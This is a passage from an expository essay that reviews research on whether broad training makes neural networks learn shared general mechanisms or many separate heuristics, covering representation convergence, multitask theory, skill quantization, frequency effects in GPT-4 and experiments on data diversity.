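where $n$ is the number of image-caption pairs, $k$ is the length of the lists, and $\mathcal{N}^{A}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^{B}_k(i)$ are the lists that models $A$ and $B$ give for pair $i$. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

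Three studies from 2026 disagree about how to read such scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, points out that bigger models can score higher simply because wider layers raise the CKA score of even unrelated networks, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions and measured how high the best match would be by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly match in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

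In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language models agree about neighbours in much detail. In a set of only 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they lengthened the lists of neighbours in proportion, to 1% of the set. They take this to mean that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that alignment rises as language models improve, but levels off for recent ones.

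In the latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that both findings depend partly on the method of measurement. Lists of a fixed length cover shorter distances as the set grows, so Koepke's test with 15 million images requires much finer agreement than the original. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers, as Gröger's team did, can by itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared language models at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction. They regard the question of whether models converge globally as still open.

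Shi and colleagues are also sceptical of *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which separates agreement about the relations between inputs from agreement about distances. That study looked for convergence across the whole dataset by linking all the inputs into a tree with the shortest total length. But such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The whole-dataset comparison therefore mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours.

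#### Similar representations, different computations

Models with similar representations may still use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to encode problems similarly but produce their answers differently.

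Much of the early similarity may be unrelated to what the models learned. In the same study, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The doubts about CKA apply to these scores too, but they make it hard to attribute a high score to broad training without an untrained baseline for comparison.

On the science, common sense and truthfulness problems, models were more alike on the ones that most of them got wrong, although the difference for common sense was negligible. But on school mathematics, they were more alike on the problems that most of them solved, with a CKA of 0.89 against 0.76 for the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so the models that succeed have to resemble each other. Cao and Yamins would predict this from the contravariance principle, but the explanation came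 after the fact, and Usama and Chang say it needs independent confirmation.

Large models differ in size, design and data at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of having more tasks, but a small experiment can do so. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained networks on geometric questions about cities and reports that learning more tasks made their representations more alike. Park describes this as partial evidence for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis.

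All of this work compares different networks, whereas the argument from breadth is about whether tasks share components within a single network. Two networks could be similar because both learned the same large collection of separate heuristics, or they could differ even though each shares components between tasks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that finding similar internal structures in different models isn't enough to show that they represent the same reality. Testing for shared components requires intervening inside one network, for example to see whether a language model uses the same components for different programming languages.

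### The cost of storing a common step

The saving from a common step has a well-known mathematical form. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Jonathan Baxter considered a learner that faces $n$ related tasks. It has to find one representation for all of them, along with a separate, simpler rule for each task that works on top of it. Leaving out constant factors, the number of examples that is enough for each task grows as

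$$m = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where $a$ is the cost of learning one task's own rule and $b$ is the cost of learning the representation. The tasks split the second cost between them. If $a = 100$ and $b = 10{,}000$, a single task needs 10,100 examples, while a hundred tasks need 200 each. Learning the hundred tasks together therefore takes 20,000 examples in all, compared with just over a million if the learner starts afresh on each one.

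The same calculation applies to storage. If a common step takes $b$ bits to store and the rest of each task takes $a$ bits, then $n$ tasks need $n(a+b)$ bits with separate copies of the common step, but only $na + b$ bits, or $a + b/n$ per task, with one shared copy.

But Baxter's theory assumes that a single representation suits all the tasks and that the learner uses one representation throughout. This assumption of sharing is why the count of solutions shrank from 100 to 10. The theory shows how much a learner gains by sharing, but not that a network will share when it could keep its solutions separate. The bound also gives only a sufficient number of examples, so a network trained on one task may need far fewer.

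Sharing has a cost of its own, too. Each task has to send its inputs to the common step in the right form and make use of what comes out. If that takes $r$ bits per task, one copy is cheaper than many only when

$$b + nr < nb, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < b\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With $b = 10{,}000$, two tasks should share the step if connecting each of them takes fewer than 5,000 bits, and a hundred tasks should share it if connecting each takes fewer than 9,900. More tasks make sharing more worthwhile, consistent with the argument from breadth. But if a step takes fewer bits to store than to connect, sharing it never saves space, however many tasks use it. A network that saved space in this way would share long procedures and keep many copies of small rules.

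It is less clear that training saves space at all. The loss doesn't directly penalise a network for storing the same step twice, but there are indirect pressures against it. Many training procedures use weight decay, which penalises large weights, and Yunis found that it also reduces the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. He also trained networks on images with either true or random labels. Both kinds of network fitted their training data, but those trained on true labels ended up with far fewer important directions in their middle layers. Training seems to find compact solutions when the data have a common structure. However, Yunis measured this within single tasks, so it doesn't show that a network will merge steps that different tasks share.

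Marty and colleagues suggest that broad pretraining could also reduce the number of additional bits a reliable rule needs, because the rule can build on structure the network has already stored from varied data. A pretrained network might then learn the reliable rule from a dataset that would lead an untrained network to learn the shortcut. This is a prediction from their theory, but all their experiments used networks that started from random weights.

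### What many goals require of an agent

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about any agent that can achieve enough different goals. It applies however the agent came about, so it does not address which mechanisms training favors. An agent here is a system that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. If the agent comes close to the best possible success rate on a wide enough range of goals, including ones that take many steps, then those probabilities can be worked out from its choices alone. In that sense, the agent contains a model of its environment.

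The proof shows how to infer a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this has the agent press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the light come on more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. When $k$ is 10, a competent agent will choose "more than", and when $k$ is 50 it will choose "at most". It should switch when $k$ is about 30, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switching point. The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal performance.

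Richens and colleagues also show that no similar result holds for agents that only have to succeed at goals one step ahead. Such an agent can pick the best action even if no one could work out from its choices how likely any outcome is. This is the strongest support for the argument from breadth, because it proves that a wide range of demanding goals requires information that easier goals don't. It also fits the orbit study, where predicting the next position didn't require the law of gravity, although that network isn't an agent in the theorem's sense.

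The theorem does not specify how the agent stores and uses the information. An agent could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right action for every combination of state and goal. This agent would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the same probabilities from its choices, yet no component of it would compute anything for more than one goal. The information could also be spread across thousands of heuristics, provided that together they gave good enough answers.

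The conditions are also demanding, because the agent has to do nearly as well as possible on every goal in the family, in a world that it can see completely. A language model that handles many requests but fails badly at some of them doesn't meet these conditions, so nothing about its world model follows from the theorem. The table would need a separate entry for every state and goal, and the number of goals grows exponentially with their length. The argument against the table as a description of a real agent therefore again depends only on how much storage it would need.

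## The reply that broad data multiplies heuristics

The argument from breadth needs networks to have some reason to save storage. Those who expect broad training to produce more heuristics doubt that this reason is strong enough. Their reply has three premises:

1. A large and varied body of text is a mixture of a few very common regularities and a long tail of rare ones.
2. A large network has room for a separate rule for each regularity.
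3. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, reinforces any rule that lowers the loss, whether or not the rule is general.

If all three hold, broader data produces more rules, and a model could be competent at thousands of tasks without any general computation. Its wide competence would then not be evidence of general mechanisms.

However, a general rule lowers the loss on more examples than a local one does, so gradient descent should reinforce it more strongly. The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that local rules are easier to reach. This is plausible, because gradient descent makes small changes that help immediately, and half an algorithm may not help at all. Once a set of local rules gets most answers right, there is also little error left to drive further improvement. But local rules can't be easier to reach on every task, since the small addition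 networks did learn an exact carrying procedure.

### Skills in order of use

The most precise account of the long tail comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, even though some abilities appear suddenly. They propose that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, or quanta, which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most frequently used units first, and the frequencies follow a power law. If $k$ is a skill's rank in order of frequency, the probability that a random example uses it is

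$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each example uses exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its examples from $b$ to $a$. A network with the $n$ most common skills then has an excess loss, compared with a network that has every skill, of

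$$L_n - L_\infty = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, 38% of examples use the most common skill, but only about one in 2,600 uses the hundredth most common. A network that has learned only the top 100 skills lacks the one it needs on 7.6% of examples. With the top 10,000, the figure is 0.77%. Learning a hundred times as many skills therefore cuts the excess loss tenfold. If every skill takes up the same number of weights $C$, a network with $N$ weights has room for about $N/C$ skills, so the excess loss falls with network size at the same rate as it does with the number of skills.

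Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a marker for the subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to compute the parity of three particular bits (whether they contained an odd or even number of 1s). Each subtask used its own set of three bits, and subtask frequencies followed a power law. Larger networks and those with more data learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Performance on a single subtask improved abruptly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

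A later analysis of the same kind of task, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), suggests why networks learn common skills before rare ones. Weights useful for common skills probably change much faster than those useful for rare ones, so the network learns its skills in stages, with little interaction between them. This would help explain how a network could acquire many separate rules without merging them.

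The evidence from language models is weaker. Across the six smallest Pythia models that Michaud's team tested, loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, though a seventh, larger model did not fit the curve. At that rate, making a model a hundred times larger lowers its loss by only about a third. The team also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped together those that changes to the weights would affect in similar ways. One group consisted of continuations of numerical sequences. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

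Most tokens also became easier to predict gradually, across several model sizes. The theory can explain this if predicting a token usually draws on many skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process without discrete skills might explain it more simply. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of network size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

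### General skills and limited room

The quantization model fits the reply well, since it describes a network that lowers its loss by learning ever rarer skills. But it doesn't specify how general each skill is, so the skills needn't be heuristics. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a module that "retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm", or more generally provides some basic skill. By that definition, a complete carrying procedure could be one quantum.

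It also creates a difficulty for the reply, which claims that a large network has room for a separate rule for every regularity. In a theory where the network's size limits how many skills it learns, there are always more useful skills than the network can hold, so saving space is worthwhile. If sharing halved the space that each skill needed, the network could hold twice as many skills, which would cut the excess loss by 29% with $\alpha = 0.5$.

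But at the exponent measured in Pythia, the same saving would lower the loss by only about 6%. Sharing therefore helps a network, but perhaps not much, and gradient descent still has to find the shared solution. The theory also treats skills as independent. Michaud's team suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic, and this would give common components a larger role.

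### Common and rare versions of a task

A model with separate rules for separate regularities should do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seven pairs of tasks, each with a common version and a rare version of similar complexity. Both models did substantially better on the common versions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four of the pairs.

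| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message by shifting each letter back | By 1 place: 82% | By 2 places: 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | From their first letters: 76% | From their second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | In alphabetical order: 80% | In reverse order: 32% |

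The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it appear widely online. Sorting is a useful control. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order was mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending numerical order were mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

In the most revealing case, the codes, McCoy's team found that GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 3% on all the others. Those three are by far the most common online, because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people use 13 to hide spoilers on internet forums. A procedure that took the size of the shift as an input should have worked about as well for 2 as for 1 and 3. Separate tables of letters for the common shifts would produce the observed pattern. Frequency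 doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, the most common of all. But the team could only estimate frequencies from public collections of text, which may differ from GPT-4's training data.

McCoy's team also found that accuracy depends on how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13, it got 51% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% if it was an improbable string of words. This effect is weaker evidence for separate rules. The probability of an output given an input can be written as

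$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

If a model's decoding of a letter is slightly uncertain, the second factor will pull its answer towards familiar text. A general procedure that sometimes made mistakes would show the same bias.

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the models couldn't do the rare tasks. They asked for answers directly, and prompting models to work step by step can raise accuracy considerably. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested OpenAI's o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, with particularly large gains on rare versions such as taking the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was common, and it needed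 less reasoning in those cases.

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4 and o1 with far more capable models, so these accuracies don't show what current systems can do. The gains may come from working through a problem in steps, which could let a model apply a general procedure that it can't carry out in one pass. They could also come from o1's additional training. Either way, frequency effects in direct answers are evidence about the computation in a single pass, and a model that writes out its reasoning can chain many passes.

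### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues propose a more pessimistic version of the reply. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when the network has several disconnected mechanisms for the same concept, such as one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples. It is entangled when behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a picture might also change the trees behind them.

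Their main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture in the same way. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. An evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the networks behind the chosen images and gradually enlarged them. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

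The pictures were effectively identical, but the networks produced them differently. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the picture were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the output, and changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. The team found similar differences with two other images. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates this as the idea that two networks can match in all their observed behaviour and still respond differently to interventions on their internal variables.

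The experiment shows that gradient descent can miss a regularity that would have let the network compute one half of a picture and reuse it for the other. It doesn't show that breadth makes this worse, because learning one image is about as narrow as training can be. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network learned to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but they leave the question open. At some point the network might switch to a single representation of symmetry, or it might become more fractured while its loss improved.

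The two networks also had different histories. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, well before anything resembling a skull, so later changes could build on it. Kumar's team think this order matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. They cite an earlier study in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it had to reach a target image without human selection. If they are right, broad pretraining could cause fractures by presenting everything at once. A model trained on calculus before it can do arithmetic reliably might develop separate arithmetic rules for calculus. No experiment in their paper tests this prediction.

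Their own evidence from language models is informal. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. In April 2025, the newer GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list, but failed in all three attempts to replace every other word in a sentence. It often also changed the neighbouring words, apparently to keep the sentence grammatical.

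These failures needn't come from duplicated mechanisms. GPT-4o might have a single procedure for picking out alternate items, which a preference for grammatical sentences then overrides, much as a preference for safe moves overrides look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Kumar and colleagues would count that interference as entanglement, but the procedure itself wouldn't be fractured. They also argue that when an error disappears in a newer model, better data coverage may only be hiding the fracture. That is possible, as the skull shows, but then good behaviour can't count as evidence against the hypothesis. Only interventions inside the models could show whether they use the same mechanism to add up pencils as to add up chickens.

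### Trying to isolate a single skill

If a broadly trained model is a collection of separate rules, we should be able to keep the rules for one task and delete the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to do this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, hoping to turn large general models into small specialised ones.

The researchers started with small networks that had learned two families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple tasks on three bits each and a composite task on all nine, and the families shared no bits. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family's composite task, then retrained the network on that task. The retraining was too brief to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from what remained of the original mechanism. Even when they removed as many neurons as that task could tolerate, they could often recover some of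 the network's ability on the second family's composite task. The result varied between training runs, and some networks did lose the second skill.

They had more success when they first trained the network further on the task they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. The penalty was

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

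where each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron. After this training they could remove more neurons, and they couldn't recover the second skill at all.

The team also tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to a specialist in Python code. They removed the neurons that seemed least important for predicting Python, then retrained the model on more Python code. After moderate retraining, the result was no better than when they removed neurons at random. The features the model uses for Python don't seem to be in a distinct set of neurons, or at least not one this method can find.

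Easy separation would have been good evidence for separate rules, but difficulty in separating skills is only weak evidence against them, so the reply hasn't clearly failed its own test. A network can have separate rules without keeping them in separate neurons. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, an idea known as superposition. In the parity experiment, the two families used different bits, so neither needed the other's results, yet their skills were still hard to separate. Entanglement is therefore poor evidence of shared computation, and Kumar's version of the reply even predicts it.

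The Llama experiment is also limited because Michaud and colleagues measured how well the reduced model predicted Python but not what else it could still do. They therefore can't tell how far they had separated predicting Python from the model's other skills. They also note that a more sophisticated way of choosing neurons might have worked better.

Another of their experiments supports the argument from breadth. They trained networks on four simple parity tasks of four bits each and a composite task that used all 16 bits. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone did. The broadly trained networks probably learned the four simple parities first and then combined the results, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a four-bit one. Networks with only one hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine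 the results. They learned much more slowly, but 19 of 40 still succeeded, so breadth must also help in some other way.

The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that many specialised systems, such as those in self-driving cars, don't need broad training. But in their networks, a rule learned for one task probably became a component of the solution to another. The reply leaves out this kind of reuse and treats each regularity as a reason to learn another separate rule.

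### When heuristics combine

In a stronger version of the reply, rules can become components. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a heuristic as any simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup or a logical operation. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The essay claims that heuristics are "all there is", meaning that they are a useful model of everything a network computes, including planning and search. It also claims that they are "all you need", meaning that models can become much more powerful mainly by learning more heuristics and new ways to combine them. On this view, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training.

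The evidence in *The Heuristics Hypothesis* includes the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic and the local rules in Othello-GPT. The essay acknowledges that this evidence is biased, because simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complicated structures. It also concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, since a large enough set of heuristics can reproduce any computation. It makes a more testable claim about interpretability, that people will be able to understand explanations built from heuristics, probably with help from AI. It guesses that explaining a single pass through a network might take between a thousand and a million heuristics.

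Once heuristics can combine freely, a bag of heuristics can also be an algorithm, as with the Othello patterns that a single loop could generate. For example, a table for addition can list the digit to write down and the carry to pass on for every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. Each of its 200 entries is a simple local rule, and applying the table to one column after another adds numbers of any length. One side could call this 200 heuristics and the other could call it the standard addition algorithm, while both agree about every step of the computation.

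The two sides can still disagree about how the number of rules grows. If a network mostly keeps separate rules for each task, the total should rise in proportion to the number of tasks. If it builds new solutions from existing components, each new task should add only the few rules specific to it. A network with separate rules should also fail on rare versions of a task even when it has all the components it needs, whereas one that combines components freely should succeed.

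GPT-4's results on codes are a small example of the first kind of failure. Shifting every letter by one place twice is the same as shifting it by two. If GPT-4 had applied its rule for a shift of 1 twice, with independent errors each time, it would have decoded about 67% of the messages with a shift of 2, but it decoded only 2%. At least when it had to answer directly, it didn't reuse the rule. A more direct test would be to train a model on a shift of 2 and see whether it also improves on shifts that it has rarely seen, such as 5 or 8. It should improve on them if it uses one procedure that takes the size of the shift as an input, but not if it uses a separate table for each shift.

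## Varying the data within one task

Data diversity here means the variety of training examples within one task, such as the number of distinct inputs, the size of the vocabulary or the number of rules the inputs can follow. If training on more varied examples of the same task makes a network learn a general rule instead of a shortcut, then some of the benefit that people credit to broad training doesn't require more tasks.

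### Two ways to copy a token

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task that two mechanisms can solve perfectly. Each training sequence has $\ell$ random tokens, a trigger token, the token to remember, another $\ell$ random tokens and then the trigger again. The network has to output the token that followed the first trigger. Because the two stretches of random tokens are equally long, that token is always in the middle of the sequence. If $\ell$ is 4, the second trigger is the 11th token and the answer is the 6th.

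A network can therefore learn to copy by position. It can also learn an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Only the induction head still works when the two stretches differ in length.

Kawata's team proved that the mix of lengths in the training data decides which mechanism a one-layer transformer learns. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with length $\ell$, the deciding quantity is

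$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The network learns a different link between two positions from each length, but every length strengthens the same link between a trigger and its earlier occurrence. The ratio compares the strongest positional link with the total. The network learns the induction head if this ratio is low enough, but fails on some sequences with unequal stretches if it is too high. The threshold falls as the number of different trigger tokens rises, because the signal for induction gets weaker.

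Diversity in this sense depends on which gap lengths appear, as well as how many. If all lengths from 1 to 10 are equally common, the ratio is 0.34, and extending the range to 100 lowers it to 0.19. But the ten lengths from 10 to 19 give a ratio of 0.14, so a few long gaps can discourage the shortcut more than a hundred lengths that include short ones.

The proof covers a very simple network whose input already includes the identity of the previous token, which a normal transformer would need another layer to compute. Training consists of one large step for each of two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues also report a similar transition in experiments with standard training.

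### Swapping a role inside a network

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for a more abstract rule and tested for it by intervention. Each prompt contains a three-token example that follows the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a second example, and the network has to supply the third. With words in place of the arbitrary tokens, "cup pen cup dog sun" should lead to "dog", and "cup pen pen dog sun" should lead to "sun". Every prompt uses freshly drawn tokens, so in the basic version of the task no token is a clue to the pattern.

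The main network was a transformer with 12 layers and about 86 million weights, trained from scratch on this task alone. When trained on varied data, it had three attention heads in an early layer that attended from the third token of the example to the matching earlier token. Their outputs were similar for prompts with the same pattern, whatever the tokens were. These outputs seemed to encode whether the third token had the role of A or B.

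To test whether the network used this record, Li and Webb swapped the role. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts to get $\hat{e}_{A,\ell}$, and over matching ABB prompts to get $\hat{e}_{B,\ell}$. They then gave the network a new ABA prompt and changed its activations $z_\ell$ at that position:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}.$$

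For ABB prompts, they did the reverse. The tokens stay the same, so a network that relies on an abstract role should complete the second example with the opposite pattern. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network does this. The table shows how the flip rate changed with four measures of diversity.

| What varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
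| Tokens in the vocabulary | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |

The number of examples is the weakest evidence, because the networks trained on few examples failed on new prompts, and a network that can't do the task isn't likely to have a mechanism for it. The vocabulary result is more informative, because the networks trained with 100 tokens solved new prompts but rarely responded to the role swap. The comparison of rules also changes the pattern length. The two-rule version uses patterns of three tokens, while the ten rules are patterns of five, such as ABCBA, so longer patterns might have contributed to the higher flip rate.

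#### High accuracy without the rule

The fourth measure distinguishes accuracy from mechanism most clearly. In the fully biased version, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The network can then identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the earlier tokens. As the bias increased, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, while accuracy on new prompts with the same bias stayed near its maximum.

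Li and Webb then ran a reversal test, in which tokens that had appeared only as A now appeared only as B. With 100 tokens, networks trained on fully biased data did badly, as expected if they had learned to associate tokens with roles. With larger vocabularies, networks did well at every level of bias.

Success on this test doesn't quite prove that a network learned the pattern. The network could instead detect which group the third token belongs to and return the second example's token from the same group. This shortcut would still give the right answer because the reversal swaps both groups at once. For the failing networks, the low flip rate and the low accuracy aren't independent evidence, because Li and Webb measured the flip rate in this experiment on prompts with reversed roles, which the biased networks already got wrong.

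For 100 tokens, two rules and no bias, Li and Webb report a flip rate of 5% in the vocabulary experiment but 98% in the bias experiment. They don't explain the difference, but longer training may be the reason, since the bias experiment used 5 million training prompts and the vocabulary experiment used 2 million. The trend within each experiment is therefore more reliable than any comparison between them.

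#### A late switch

Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. When they kept training the networks with 50 or 100 tokens long past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. These networks had first learned a solution based on simple statistics of the tokens, then replaced it with one based on roles. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, except that these networks could already handle new prompts. The switch happened without weight decay, so a penalty on large weights can't have caused it.

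The order in which accuracy and flip rate rose depended on the size of the network. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it reached 95% accuracy, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A network with two layers and about half a million weights already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged, though it took longer to converge than the large network took to solve the task. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. This fits the premise, shared by both sides of the dispute, that spare capacity lets a network avoid general solutions. But the large network eventually found the general solution too, even though it still had spare capacity and was given no other task.

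#### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also tested whether the result depends on the transformer's design. Using varied data with 10,000 tokens, they changed one feature of the transformer at a time, such as making each attention head use the same projection for everything it reads. Flip rates stayed at 100% in two of the three variants and averaged about 90% in the third. An MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate also fell as the bias in the data rose.

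A second task gave similar results. The network read two name-attribute pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and then had to give the attribute of one of the names. When the network was trained on varied data, editing the internal marker that linked each name to its attribute made it answer with the other attribute every time. When it was trained on fully biased data, the same edit worked only 44% of the time. Li and Webb conclude that these mechanisms arise mainly from data diversity, not architecture. How the MLP carries them out is still unknown.

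Yang and colleagues had earlier found three kinds of attention head in pretrained language models: one infers the abstract roles, another predicts which role comes next, and a third turns that role back into a token. Li and Webb's small transformers developed only the first kind. To apply the pattern, these transformers kept the two tokens of the second example in separate directions of the residual stream and rotated those directions, depending on the pattern, until the right token was in position to become the output. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies might produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this.

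### Recalling known problems or solving new ones

The idea that a certain amount of variety can change a network's method is older. In 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained up to 16 pairs of an input $x_j$, which was a list of eight numbers, and an output

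$$y_j = w \cdot x_j + \text{noise}.$$

The hidden weights $w$ were the same throughout a prompt but differed between prompts, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. In training, $w$ came from a fixed set of $M$ vectors. Raventós and colleagues call each vector a task and $M$ the "task diversity". But the network does the same job for every vector, so $M$ measures data diversity in the sense used here.

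There are two good ways to do this job. A network can recall the $M$ vectors from training and average them according to how well each one fits the prompt:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{recall}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that works out the weights from the prompt alone:

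$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and outputs seen so far. Recall is the best possible method for problems from the training set but does badly on new ones, while ridge regression is the best method for new problems.

With up to about 64 vectors, the networks performed like the recall method, and with more, they became more like ridge regression. To find where this change became stable, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more prompts without adding vectors. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, the extra prompts made the networks more like the recall method, and so worse at new problems. Above it, the extra prompts made them more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

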